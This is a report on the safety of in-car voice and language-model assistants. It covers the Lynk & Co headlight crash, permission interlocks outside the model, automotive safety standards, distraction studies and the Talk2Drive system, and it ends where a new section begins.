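None of these accounts establishes that a language model interpreted the command. CleanTechnica calls the assistant a chatbot but gives no evidence about its software. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026) identifies the car's system as LYNK Flyme Auto but does not explain how it processes speech. Zhang Xiang, who heads the secretariat of an international association of vehicle engineers, told Global Times that the cause was in the voice recognition and control logic. That description could apply equally to a language model or to an older system that matches set phrases.

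The crash is still relevant to language-model assistants because both kinds of system end by sending an instruction to the software that controls the lamps. If that software accepts "headlights off" while the car is moving, it will accept it no matter which program sent it.

A language model would also make the fault harder to find. A phrase-matching system usually repeats its mistakes, so a tester who tries the right phrase once will see the headlights go out. A language model might handle the same phrase correctly 999 times and fail once. Language models also accept loosely worded requests, so far more phrases might turn off the headlights by mistake.

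### How one misheard request led to a crash

The chain of events began with a misinterpretation. Engineers can make such errors rarer, but they cannot rule them out in a noisy cabin where people speak as they please.

This error was dangerous because the assistant could control the headlights. Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) explains that a headlight switch once closed an electrical circuit. In newer cars, central computers control the headlights, windows and air conditioning through software, and the voice system is one more source of commands. Jennifer Sensiba argues in CleanTechnica that this breaks the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that a program should get only the access it needs for its job, and asks why the assistant had access to the headlights at all.

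That goes a little further than the crash justifies. A driver entering a tunnel may reasonably want to turn the headlights on by voice, and turning them on by mistake rarely hurts anyone. Least privilege could mean letting the assistant turn the headlights on but not off.

The car also had no working interlock. Its sensors measured its speed, but no rule blocked the command while the car was moving.

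Finally, the driver tried to recover by using the same voice assistant that had just failed. The car's speed is not public, but at 30 metres per second, a car travels 75 metres during a request that takes one second to speak and 1.5 seconds to answer. By then the driver has heard only the beginning of a refusal, and the car will travel another 75 metres in the dark if the driver tries again.

A physical control would have been faster, but the sources disagree about whether the Z20 had a useful one. CleanTechnica states that Lynk & Co had removed the headlight stalk. Lynk & Co owners told Gasgoo that they could pull the high-beam lever and hold it until the lights came back. Both accounts could be partly right if the lever flashed the high beams but did not control the ordinary headlights. Gasgoo adds that owners had to restart the system to restore normal operation.

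A backup that only experienced owners know about is weak support for a safety case, and it may not help the maker much in court either. Lei Wen, a lawyer whom Gasgoo interviewed, said the maker's liability could depend on whether it had told owners how to use the physical controls.

Some owners also told Gasgoo that they had noticed the fault long before the crash. Either their experience never reached the engineers who could have fixed it, or nobody acted on it in time.

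### A repair that needs no better model

Lynk & Co announced a fix on 26 February, the day after the crash. It sent the cars a software update over the air, and Mu Jun said that drivers could now turn off the headlights of a moving car only by hand.

This rule depends only on where the command came from, what it would do and whether the car is moving, not on what the driver said or what the assistant understood. The headlights will therefore stay on even if the assistant misunderstands people as often as before.

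The rule is also much easier to test than a better model would be. As with the windscreen heater's interlock, testers can send "headlights off" straight to the lamp controller at a range of speeds, instead of running tens of thousands of trials with realistic speech.

Zeekr, another Geely brand whose cars had a similar fault, seems to have started by improving how its system interprets commands. Internet Info Agency reported on 8 March that the company had refined the handling of vague commands and was reviewing safety-related functions across its range. Better interpretation reduces mistakes, but unless a rule prevents it, an unexpected phrase can still switch off the headlights.

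The Lynk & Co repair also has gaps. In the statement, Mu Jun did not specify whether "manually" includes the touchscreen, where a driver could also press the wrong thing, or explain how a driver should get the lights back if they go off for some other reason. The announced rule covers only headlights, although a mistaken command to the wipers or the windscreen demister could also leave a driver unable to see.

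### What owners found in other cars

After the crash, owners of other cars tried to turn off their own headlights by voice. The results, as Internet Info Agency summarised them on 27 February, varied widely:

| Car | Result of a voice command while driving |
|---|---|
| Zeekr models | "Turn off all lights" switched off the headlights |
| Deepal S05 | The same command switched off the exterior lights |
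| Tesla | The car told the driver to park first |
| Xiaomi | The car required the gear selector to be in Park |
| XPeng | Possible only through a shortcut that the owner had set up |

Zeekr's customer service said its cars did not normally allow this while driving, but the owners' tests contradicted that. Gasgoo found that even Lynk & Co's own models differed, with some refusing the command in Drive.

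These were informal tests on social media, with unknown software versions and few attempts. They are better evidence of failure than of safety. If a car turns off its headlights even once in such a test, its interlock is missing or incomplete, but a car that refuses one phrase might still accept another.

Ismail notes that the cars mostly blocked direct requests to turn off the headlights, but some models accepted a vague request about "all" the lights. The designers had probably blocked a particular request rather than the action. If the software looks for "headlights off" in the driver's request, "all lights off" does not match, although it also turns off the headlights.

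### The model proposes and a list decides

In a more reliable design, the language model only proposes an action, and a program outside the model looks up whether the car allows it in its present state. Gasgoo describes a "safety gate" of this kind, which checks the car's speed, whether it is moving and whether it is dark outside, then rejects a dangerous command or asks for confirmation.

For a request to turn off all the lights, the steps could be as follows:

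1. The model produces a tool call for "all lights off".
2. The program breaks this into separate actions, such as reading lights off, cabin lights off and headlights off.
3. It reads the car's speed and gear from the car's own sensors. It does not accept the model's description of the situation, which could be wrong as well.
4. It looks up each action in a fixed list.
5. It turns off the reading and cabin lights, leaves the headlights on and has the assistant tell the driver why.

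A short list for an invented car might look like this:

| Proposed action | Parked | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reading lights off | Allow | Allow |
| Headlights on | Allow | Allow |
| Headlights off | Allow | Block |
| Wipers off | Allow | Block if the sensor detects rain |
| Tailgate open | Ask for confirmation | Block |
| Any action not on the list | Block | Block |

The last row matters because designers cannot foresee every bad command. A list of forbidden actions lets through any bad command they forgot, while an omission from a list of permitted actions causes a refusal, which is usually annoying but harmless. For the same reason, the program should treat the car as moving if the speed signal is missing.

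The check should be as close to the lamps as possible, so that commands from phone apps and custom shortcuts also pass through it. Since the Lynk & Co rule still lets drivers turn off the headlights by hand, each command also needs a label showing its source, which the assistant must not be able to change.

A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 centimetres during a 10 ms lookup of this kind and 27 metres during a 0.9-second review by a second language model.

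Asking for confirmation is a weaker safeguard than blocking. The assistant may mistake a murmured "ok" for consent, as the freight agents did, and a driver in the habit of confirming harmless requests might also confirm a dangerous one. For headlights at speed, a flat refusal has little downside, because the driver can still use the manual control.

The main obstacle may be commercial. Gasgoo points out that customers rarely praise a car for refusing a dangerous request but quickly complain when it fails to understand a simple one.

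### What a list cannot decide

A list works well when the car can measure everything that makes an action dangerous. Headlights are an easy case, since there is hardly ever a good reason to switch them off by voice while driving. High beams are harder because they help on an empty road but dazzle other drivers on a busy one. The rule therefore needs a camera that detects oncoming cars, and is only as reliable as that camera. Opening a rear window may be fine, but it is dangerous if a small child is leaning against it. If the car cannot detect the child, the designer must choose between blocking a useful function and accepting some risk.

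The car's state can also change after the check. A driver may turn off the headlights while parked, which the list permits, and then pull away in the dark. Preventing that requires a separate rule that turns the headlights on whenever the car moves at night.

Blocking an action can also be dangerous. If a damaged sensor indicates after a crash that the car is still moving, a rule that keeps the doors locked while the car is moving could trap the people inside. A permission list also cannot start an action, so although it could have stopped the Z20's headlights from going off, it could not have made the assistant turn them back on.

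The largest gap is in what the assistant tells the driver, because a false statement involves no command to block. A program can check some statements against the car's sensors, such as a claim that the headlights are on when they are off. It cannot check advice this way. For example, a driver might ask whether it is safe to keep driving with a brake warning light on, and the assistant might wrongly say yes.

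### Physical controls and the question of a recall

China was moving towards physical controls before the crash. On 12 February, 13 days earlier, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft revision of GB 4094, the mandatory standard for vehicle controls and their symbols. Carz (2026) reports that under the draft, drivers must be able to find the physical controls without looking, and basic functions must still work if the car's system crashes.

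It is less clear whether the draft covers the main headlight switch. Under lighting, Carz lists turn signals, hazard lights and the horn. The Turkish technology site CHIP Online, in *Çin'den otomobiller için yeni kural* (2026), adds high beams.

The starting date is uncertain too. Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) gives July 2027 for all newly made cars. SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026) says the clauses on physical controls would apply to new models from early 2028 if the standard takes effect in January 2027 as proposed.

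Internet Info Agency also cites simulated tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing body, in which drivers took 1.2 seconds on average to turn on the hazard lights with a button and 4.7 seconds with a touchscreen. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 36 metres in the shorter time and 141 metres in the longer.

On 10 October, the ministry and three other agencies proposed broader rules. According to Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026), virtual controls for lighting, wipers and defrosting would need physical backups. Carmakers would have to test smart-cabin software in real vehicles, under routine and extreme conditions, and could no longer simply accept their suppliers' test reports. That last requirement would affect carmakers that buy their language models from other companies.

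The draft would also require carmakers to analyse how new designs could fail in extreme situations, as Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026) reports. Such an analysis should reveal a missing headlight interlock. But in the published accounts, neither draft specifically requires a car to refuse a dangerous voice command. Physical controls help drivers recover once the lights are out, but only if they can find the controls in time.

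The October proposal would affect cars already on sale. AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026) explains that makers of approved models would have to file information about their innovative designs by 1 July 2027. If they failed to file and the cars had safety hazards, the makers would have to stop production and recall the cars. The public consultation ended on 10 November.

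Lynk & Co had not formally recalled the Z20 by 2 March, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026), and no recall over the headlights seems to have followed. Some experts told Caixin that a software update was not enough and that a recall would give the public more transparency and assurance. In August, China's market regulator announced recalls by several carmakers, including Geely, but those were for emergency door releases that were hard to find and use.

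## The road-vehicle standards applied to a voice assistant

International standards can lead a carmaker to block the voice command "headlights off" in a moving car even if no law requires it. Engineers who follow the standards have to work out what happens if the headlights go off, and then protect against it in proportion to the danger.

The example is an imagined assistant in an ordinary car with a human driver. A language model in the cloud answers questions, sets the navigation, and switches the cabin lights and headlights on and off through tool calls.

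### Rating the loss of headlights

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is the main standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. It applies only to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and it covers changes to existing systems. Adding an assistant to an older car through a software update is one such change.

Engineers list the hazardous events and rate each one on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give the classes:

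| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High | – |

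Together, the three classes determine the event's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The standard uses a table, but adding the class numbers gives the same result if S, E and C are all at least 1. A total of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. An event with a lower total gets no ASIL and is rated QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary good engineering is enough.

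Suppose both headlights go out on an unlit road at night. A crash at speed could kill, so severity is S3.

Exposure is the likelihood of being in a situation where the fault would matter, not the likelihood of the fault itself, according to the automotive consultancy Kugler Maag. For lights that go out at night, engineers estimate the share of a car's operating time that falls at night, often assuming 400 hours of driving a year. The standard's guidance assigns class E3 to situations that take up 1 to 10% of operating time, which is 4 to 40 of those 400 hours. Fast driving on unlit roads plausibly falls in that range. If the analysts count all driving after dark, many owners will exceed 40 hours and the class becomes E4.

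How often the assistant mishears people has no place in this calculation, so buying a better language model does not lower the level.

Controllability depends largely on the other controls in the cabin. The guidance reserves C2 for events in which at least 90% of drivers could avoid harm. A stalk that turns the lights back on immediately supports a C2 rating. If drivers have to search a touchscreen in the dark, C3 is more realistic.

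| Assumptions about the headlight failure | S | E | C | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit roads only, stalk within reach | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | B |
| Unlit roads only, no quick way to restore the lights | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| All night driving, stalk within reach | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| All night driving, no quick way to restore the lights | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

These ratings are illustrative, since ISO 26262 prescribes no level for headlights and each carmaker has to justify its own. For comparison, Abbaspour and colleagues assign level A to the failure of the rear lights on both sides, B to the failure of brake lights and D to an airbag that goes off unprompted. The ratings in the table range from B to D because of two judgements about how people drive and what they can reach, so a reviewer should check those first.

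### Why the language model cannot carry the rating

A higher level means stricter design and testing. In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (2025), Molly O'Brien of the certification company exida explains that assessors judge hardware by its calculated probability of failure, but judge software by how its developers designed and checked it. Several of the usual software checks do not work directly on a neural network:

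| Usual check | Purpose | Problem with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each requirement to the code | Show that the software fulfils every requirement | No identifiable group of parameters implements "never switch the headlights off while moving" |
| Measure how much of the code the tests ran | Find unintended functions | Nearly every request runs the same code, so one request can give almost full coverage |
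| Test each building block alone | Show that the parts work | A single layer has no task of its own that a tester could specify |

The explanations in the last column go a little beyond O'Brien's slides, but the conclusion is the same. These checks assume that people wrote the behaviour in code, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from training data.

The practical answer is to put the requirement somewhere else. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a safety requirement between components if those components are independent enough. For the imagined assistant, the steps would be:

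1. The analysts set a safety goal: the car must not lose its headlights while moving in the dark. It has level B.
2. They give the whole of level B to the lamp controller, which contains a rule that blocks "headlights off" from the assistant unless the car is standing still. A few lines of ordinary code can do this, and every check in the table works on them.
3. The language model gets no level and stays at QM.
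4. The engineers show that the assistant cannot disable the rule. It must not be able to overwrite the controller's memory, use up its processing time, fake the speed signal or pass off its own command as the driver's.

Most of the work is in the fourth step. The speed signal is now part of the safety function, so it must also meet level B, or the controller has to assume the car is moving whenever the signal is doubtful.

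Lynk & Co announced essentially this repair after its headlight crash, though there is no published account of the company using ISO 26262 to arrive at it. The rule cannot turn the lights on, so the safety case also needs a stalk or automatic headlights that work without the assistant.

The navigation function would probably be rated QM too. A wrong destination is a nuisance, and a driver who can see the road can usually deal with a bad instruction.

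### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

A QM rating concerns faults, so an AI component with that rating may still need analysis under ISO 21448, which deals with functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. Abbaspour and colleagues, at the chip maker Qualcomm, describe a persistent mistake in the industry, where engineers see the QM rating and conclude that the component needs no further safety analysis.

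One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A car is on a similar road next to a motorway, but the software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts. The fault analysis rated severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, a total of 6, which gives a rating of QM (quality management). Under ISO 21448, severity and controllability above zero were enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk, despite the low exposure.

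The same reasoning applies to the imagined assistant, but less directly. ISO 21448 was written mainly for driver assistance and automated driving, where the car must understand its surroundings, so a carmaker that uses it for a voice assistant is applying the method beyond its main purpose. Feakins and colleagues do this for the delay in spoken driving commands, which seems reasonable because a model can be slow without malfunctioning.

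The central idea is the triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a design limit into dangerous behaviour. For the assistant, two stand out.

Heavy rain on the roof might cause a *misheard command*. The speech recogniser drops a word, and the model produces a valid command for the wrong lamps. Better microphones make this less likely, and the rule in the lamp controller limits the harm.

Weak mobile coverage might cause a *late answer*. A driver 40 metres from a junction, travelling at 50 km/h, asks whether to turn left or right. That leaves 2.9 seconds to ask the question and get an answer. The median waits in the freight-negotiation test, measured from the end of the caller's speech, were already around 2.5 seconds. If the answer arrives when the car is in the junction, the driver may brake or swerve, so even a correct answer can be a hazard. No interlock can prevent this. The assistant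 could drop an answer that is too late to use, or the navigation could show the turn early enough that the driver doesn't need to ask.

Foreseeable misuse adds cases such as a passenger saying "lights off" as a joke, or a driver repeating a failed request instead of reaching for the stalk.

The engineers then have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for this, such as requiring that the new system be at least as good as the one it replaces, or that its benefits outweigh the risks it adds. They also give a sample target of no more than one undesired event per million kilometres. By the arithmetic for event-free tests, showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3 million kilometres. A car that runs 400 hours a year at an average of 50 km/h covers 20,000 kilometres, so 150 cars would need a year, during which a cloud model is likely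 to change.

### ISO/PAS 8800: the AI itself

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It covers AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can produce faster than a full standard. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 applies when a safety-critical component contains an AI model and the risk can be traced to the model's behaviour.

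Whether it applies to the imagined assistant therefore depends on the function. If the lamp controller blocks every dangerous "off" command, a carmaker could argue that the language model adds little to that risk. The argument is harder to make for late answers and bad advice, because no other component catches them before they reach the driver.

*Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) reports that the document has 49 requirements, all in the last nine of its 15 clauses. The table adds what each of those nine clauses might mean for the assistant.

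| Clause | Subject | Possible work for the imagined assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Safety management | Name who is responsible and plan the work |
| 8 | Assurance argument | Argue that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 9 | AI safety requirements | Limit misheard light commands and late replies |
| 10 | Choice of technology and architecture | Choose a model; keep the lamp rule outside it |
| 11 | Data | Specify speakers, noise and phrases for the datasets |
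| 12 | Verification and validation | Test the model alone, then in the car |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Trace how a wrong tool call could arise |
| 14 | Measures during operation | Collect incidents and re-approve a changed model |
| 15 | Confidence in development tools | Check the software that trains and tests the model |

The assurance argument in clause 8 is a safety case for the AI part that runs throughout development. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld describe points at which the team evaluates the argument and, if it no longer holds, returns to the safety requirements. Evaluation continues after the car is sold. Clause 14 also covers re-approval of a modified AI system before it goes back into use, which is awkward for a carmaker whose supplier updates a cloud model on its own schedule.

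The data clause is the most distinctive. It requires developers to specify, design, build, check for weaknesses, verify and maintain a dataset, much as older standards require for code. They must also link each safety requirement to the data requirements that support it, and each data requirement back to the safety requirements it supports. For example, if the assistant must understand lighting commands at motorway speed, the dataset must include recordings made at that speed.

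A carmaker can do this for a small speech recogniser that it trains itself, but not for a purchased language model with undisclosed training data. For the purchased model, it can apply the same discipline only to its own test data and to any examples it uses for further training. O'Brien recommends finding the factors that most affect the model's performance, then checking that the test data cover the full range of those factors and that customers stay within that range.

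O'Brien also gives a formula for moving test results to new conditions. The expected failure rate is the sum, over all conditions, of the failure rate in each condition times how often it occurs:

λ = Σ λ(x) · p(x)

Suppose the assistant mishears 1% of requests in a quiet cabin and 8% in a noisy one. In a family car where 10% of requests are made in noise, it mishears 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7% of requests. In a delivery van where half of requests are made in noise, it mishears 4.5%. The carmaker would not need to repeat every test for the van, but it would need an accurate figure for the share of van requests made in noise. The formula does not cover conditions that nobody tested.

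### Value alignment in a few short sections

ISO/PAS 8800 also mentions value alignment, which it defines as behaviour in line with human values and people's expectations of the system. Researchers on general-purpose AI treat this as a central safety problem. Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on it in the document, which suggest five methods.

- *Adversarial testing* means trying to provoke bad behaviour. A carmaker can do this itself, in the car.
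- *An ethical framework* gives the team a way to argue about acceptability, including who bears the risk.
- *Value specification* means stating the desired values. For a purchased model, this mostly comes down to written instructions in the prompt.
- *Reward modelling* means training the model on judgements of its answers. It takes large resources and mostly happens at the upstream company.
- *Robustness testing* measures how the model copes with changed inputs on a defined task.

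A carmaker can carry out most of these. Writing instructions will be the easiest, but it is also the weakest. Feakins and colleagues say this method is untested in safety-critical settings and cite a comparison with "a fox guarding the henhouse", because it relies on the model to control its own behaviour.

"Human values" may be too grand a term for an assistant with such narrow powers. In everyday use, the assistant should do what a sensible driver means. It should not refuse to turn on the fog lights because the request mentions danger, and it should not agree that a driver is fit to continue after three beers because the driver wants to hear it. The fog-light case can go into a test list with a pass mark, but the drinking case is much harder to specify, and the five methods do not determine what the pass mark should be.

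That complaint applies beyond value alignment. O'Brien points out that the industry has not agreed how to show that a company has reduced AI risk to an acceptable level. The document's open wording leaves room for new methods, but it also lets two companies claim to follow it with very different evidence. Companies seem to make little use of it so far. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve professionals and researchers and found that some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations largely lacked formal procedures for following it. Twelve people are too few to represent the industry, and the document was less than two years old at the time.

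### Which documents bind

All three ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. But carmakers commonly expect their suppliers to follow ISO 26262, so a voice-software company may first learn about ASILs from a purchase contract.

UL 4600 is voluntary as well. The American standards body UL first published it in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It is built around the safety case and lists in detail what one should address, but it sets no general pass mark for driving performance. The imagined assistant falls outside it because a person drives the car. If the same assistant worked in a robotaxi and a passenger could tell it to pull over, it would be part of the autonomous vehicle, and that vehicle's safety case should cover its mistakes. A carmaker may also draw on the lists for an ordinary car, though it doesn't have to.

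United Nations vehicle regulations are different, because they become binding in the countries that apply them. Two are relevant.

UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which help with both steering and speed for sustained periods while the driver remains responsible. It does not cover an assistant that only chats, gives directions and switches lights. But if the spoken command "change lanes" could trigger a manoeuvre, the command would be an input to a driver control assistance system, and the carmaker would have to account for it.

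The newer regulation covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185, covering vehicles including cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. Governments have six months after formal notification to object to a new UN regulation, so this one was not yet in force in early December.

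Regulation 185 is relevant here mainly for its method, which requires manufacturers to present a safety case, run a safety management system and monitor their vehicles in use. At the forum's March session, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these elements than is usual in vehicle regulation. A parallel text, meant for worldwide use, requires the safety case to show that the system can perform the entire driving task, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises it. That wording excludes the imagined assistant. Under these rules, a safety case will soon be a legal duty for self-driving cars but not for voice assistants. The EU AI Act changes little here, since it leaves most vehicle requirements to EU vehicle law.

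None of these documents contains a response time for voice assistants. They deal with time in other ways:

| Document | Force | How it deals with time |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary, often contractual | Engineers work out the shortest time from a fault to possible harm |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | The developer sets targets; a late output can count as an insufficiency |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | The developer derives limits for the AI part |
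| UL 4600 | Voluntary | The safety case has to justify the timing of the autonomous vehicle |
| UN Regulation 171 | Binding where applied | Limits on warnings to inattentive drivers |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, not yet in force | Timing belongs to the driving system's safety case |

Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of deriving a time limit under ISO/PAS 8800. Their hands-off system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if its confidence in its location drops too far. A carmaker would have to derive limits for spoken replies in a similar way, starting from what the driver is waiting for.

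### The assistant that only speaks

Without tool calls, the assistant cannot switch off any lights, but it can still distract the driver mentally and visually. Guidance on distraction comes more from road-safety agencies and consumer testing than from the ISO documents.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) planned driver-distraction guidelines in three phases. It issued the first, on built-in screens and controls, in 2013. Under these voluntary guidelines, a single glance away from the road should last no more than 2 seconds, and all the glances for one task should total no more than 12 seconds. The second phase dealt with phones and other portable devices. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) note in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* that NHTSA has never published the third, which was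 to cover voice. Researchers therefore apply the screen limits to voice assistants, though glance limits are a poor way to judge a system that works mainly by sound.

NHTSA has since proposed a simulator study in which drivers would do three tasks by voice and the same three by touchscreen, plus a fourth by voice only. Consumer Reports' *CR comments to NHTSA on proposed information collection* supports the study but notes that the plan does not explicitly include driving with no extra task. Without that comparison, the study could show that voice is better than a touchscreen, but not how much worse it is than just driving.

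Euro NCAP's ratings have no legal force either, but buyers see the stars. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives up to 30 points, of which 25 are for monitoring the driver and 5 for the controls. It accepts voice for choosing a destination, calling a contact or finding music, provided that the car has a dedicated button for voice and another way to do the same thing. Lights are stricter:

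| Function | Controls that can earn points |
|---|---|
| Choosing a destination | Voice, with a voice button and an alternative |
| Ordinary headlights | Physical control, fixed touch control or a menu of at most two steps |
| High beams | Physical control only |
| Cabin lights | Physical control or fixed touch control |

A carmaker may still offer voice control of the headlights, because the protocol only sets out what earns points. A car earns no points for refusing "headlights off" at speed, and all the light controls together are worth half a point. The controls do have to show the driver whether the exterior lights are on.

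The voice test in Euro NCAP's *General Vehicle Controls Test Procedure* (2025) is undemanding. A native speaker reads seven phrases, such as "Get me to the nearest petrol station", normally in a stationary car with an internet connection. The procedure sets no time limit for the response. If each phrase is tried once and works, the failure rate for such phrases could still be as high as 35% (95% upper confidence bound), and the result doesn't cover road noise or a lost connection.

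Cameras that watch the driver earn the larger share of the points. They must detect a single look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds, and repeated glances away that add up to 10 seconds within half a minute. They must also keep working while the driver talks. But they measure distraction by where the driver looks, so they will class a driver who is deep in conversation with eyes on the road as attentive.

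### What conversation does to a driver

Monk and colleagues tested this kind of distraction on public roads in Maryland. Two of the five researchers work at Google, and the others at the consulting firm Exponent. The team recruited 32 drivers, aiming for 24 usable participants, and had them drive a Chevrolet with a pre-release version of Google's conversational assistant, Gemini Live. A device on the collarbone vibrated every 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver had to respond by pressing a small switch on one finger. Each missed or late press suggests the driver's attention was elsewhere. Glasses with cameras recorded every look at the screen.

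The drivers also followed a route on the screen without doing anything else, talked on a hands-free phone, and did a deliberately hard test in which they checked sums while memorising words.

| Task | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the route only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s |
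| Gemini, one question | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s |
| Gemini, conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s |
| Sums and word memory | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s |

Talking to Gemini took about as much attention as a phone call, and longer conversations were no more demanding. Monk and colleagues conclude that the results support safe deployment, partly because large studies of everyday driving have not found more crashes during hands-free calls. Drivers may compensate by slowing down or falling silent when traffic gets difficult.

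A conversation with Gemini caused drivers to miss about 14 more signals in every 100 than following the route did. When they did respond, they took 0.99 seconds instead of 0.89, a difference of only 2 metres of road at the 45 mph limit. The missed signals seem the greater concern, since a fast reaction time doesn't help a driver who does not notice a cyclist. The comparison with phone calls is reassuring only if drivers use an assistant about as much as they use a phone, and people who call for ten minutes a day might talk to an assistant for an hour.

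The average glance lasted 0.7 seconds, far below the 2-second limit, but some individual glances may have exceeded it. Total glance time depends on how long each task lasted, and one question to Gemini took 35 seconds on average. During that task, drivers looked at the screen for nearly 10 seconds per minute, compared with about 3 when they only followed the route. Opening Gemini took two taps on the screen, which probably explains part of the difference. Only the single question met NHTSA's criterion, which requires at least 85% of drivers to keep their total glance time within 12 seconds. The longer conversation did not meet it, although total glance time averaged 10.1 seconds.

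The route avoided highways, the participants already used voice assistants at least three times a week, and none were over 60.

*ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study, had more favourable results. Forty drivers each completed three drives of about 15 minutes: one with a ChatGPT-based companion, one with an agent that only played set phrases and one with no agent. Hazards included a child running into the road and a car cutting in. With the ChatGPT companion, drivers accelerated and braked more evenly and kept a steadier position in the lane.

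That may be a benefit, but the drivers were 24 years old on average, and none of them had to talk to the companion. After each hazard, a human operator played a prepared sympathetic reply, so the experiment did not test the model's own replies or response times when they mattered most. Steady driving is also different from noticing a hazard early.

Conversation could help most when the driver is tired. ETSC's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025) describes simulated late-night drives in which people listened to an assistant, repeated its phrases, answered its questions or did nothing. Repeating and answering kept them most alert. Conversation demands attention, which seems harmful in a busy town but may be useful on an empty road at night, so a single workload limit would not suit both.

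### Slow replies

The evidence on delay is much thinner. In *The Importance of Timing* (2024), Sogemeier, Forster and colleagues had six experts use a voice assistant in a driving simulator and rate different delays. The experts liked 1.5 seconds best and disagreed most about faster replies. The researchers advise a maximum of 5 seconds to keep drivers satisfied. Pipecat's median of 2.6 seconds in the freight test would meet that limit, and its 95th percentile of 4.6 seconds would only just meet it. But the panel was very small, and its satisfaction ratings don't show whether an answer would arrive in time to be useful, such as before the driver reaches a junction.

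An older analysis, *A Secondary Assessment of the Impact of Voice Interface Turn Delays*, is more relevant to safety. It examines how the delay between command and reply relates to drivers' attention and arousal on real roads, using data from four production cars and a mounted smartphone. Those systems predate language models, which can take far longer to answer and can make the wait harder for drivers to predict.

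Neither Monk and colleagues nor Bond and colleagues varied the delay, so their results cannot show whether a driver who has waited six seconds starts to look at the screen, asks again or forgets the question. It would be easy to test this with Monk and colleagues' equipment by asking the same questions, giving replies after 1, 3, 6 and 10 seconds, and counting missed signals and glances during the wait. Until then, a carmaker that writes "replies within 5 seconds" into a safety case has evidence that drivers will tolerate the wait but very little evidence that they will stay attentive during it.

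## Talk2Drive: a safety argument for spoken driving commands

Talk2Drive changes how a car drives when a passenger says something like "drive faster" or "I'm in a hurry". Voice assistants that only switch lights or answer questions leave the driving to a person. Engineers at Purdue University in Indiana built Talk2Drive with money from Toyota and published the code. In June 2026, Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, used that code to try to write a safety argument for spoken driving commands, but they had to leave several of the argument's claims incomplete.

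### From a remark to a driving command

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, describe the system, which the team presented at a conference in September 2024. They installed it in a 2019 Lexus that already ran Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving cars. A request passes through five steps:

1. Whisper, a speech recogniser, turns the passenger's words into text.
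2. A program adds a written description of the situation, such as the car's speed, the vehicle ahead, the speed limit and the weather. It can also add the passenger's comments on earlier trips.
3. GPT-4, running in the cloud, reads all this along with a few worked examples. Each example has a request, a short thought and an action. GPT-4 then writes a thought of its own and a few lines of code.
4. Two fixed checks inspect the code. If its format is invalid, the car ignores it. If its values are unsafe, for example a target speed above the limit, the car refuses to run it.
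5. The car runs the code, which changes settings such as the target speed and how far ahead on its path the steering aims.

According to Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows*, the language model only assisted the car's driving. Autoware still followed the path and controlled the pedals and steering, so the car kept driving with its old settings when GPT-4 was slow to reply.

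### The field results

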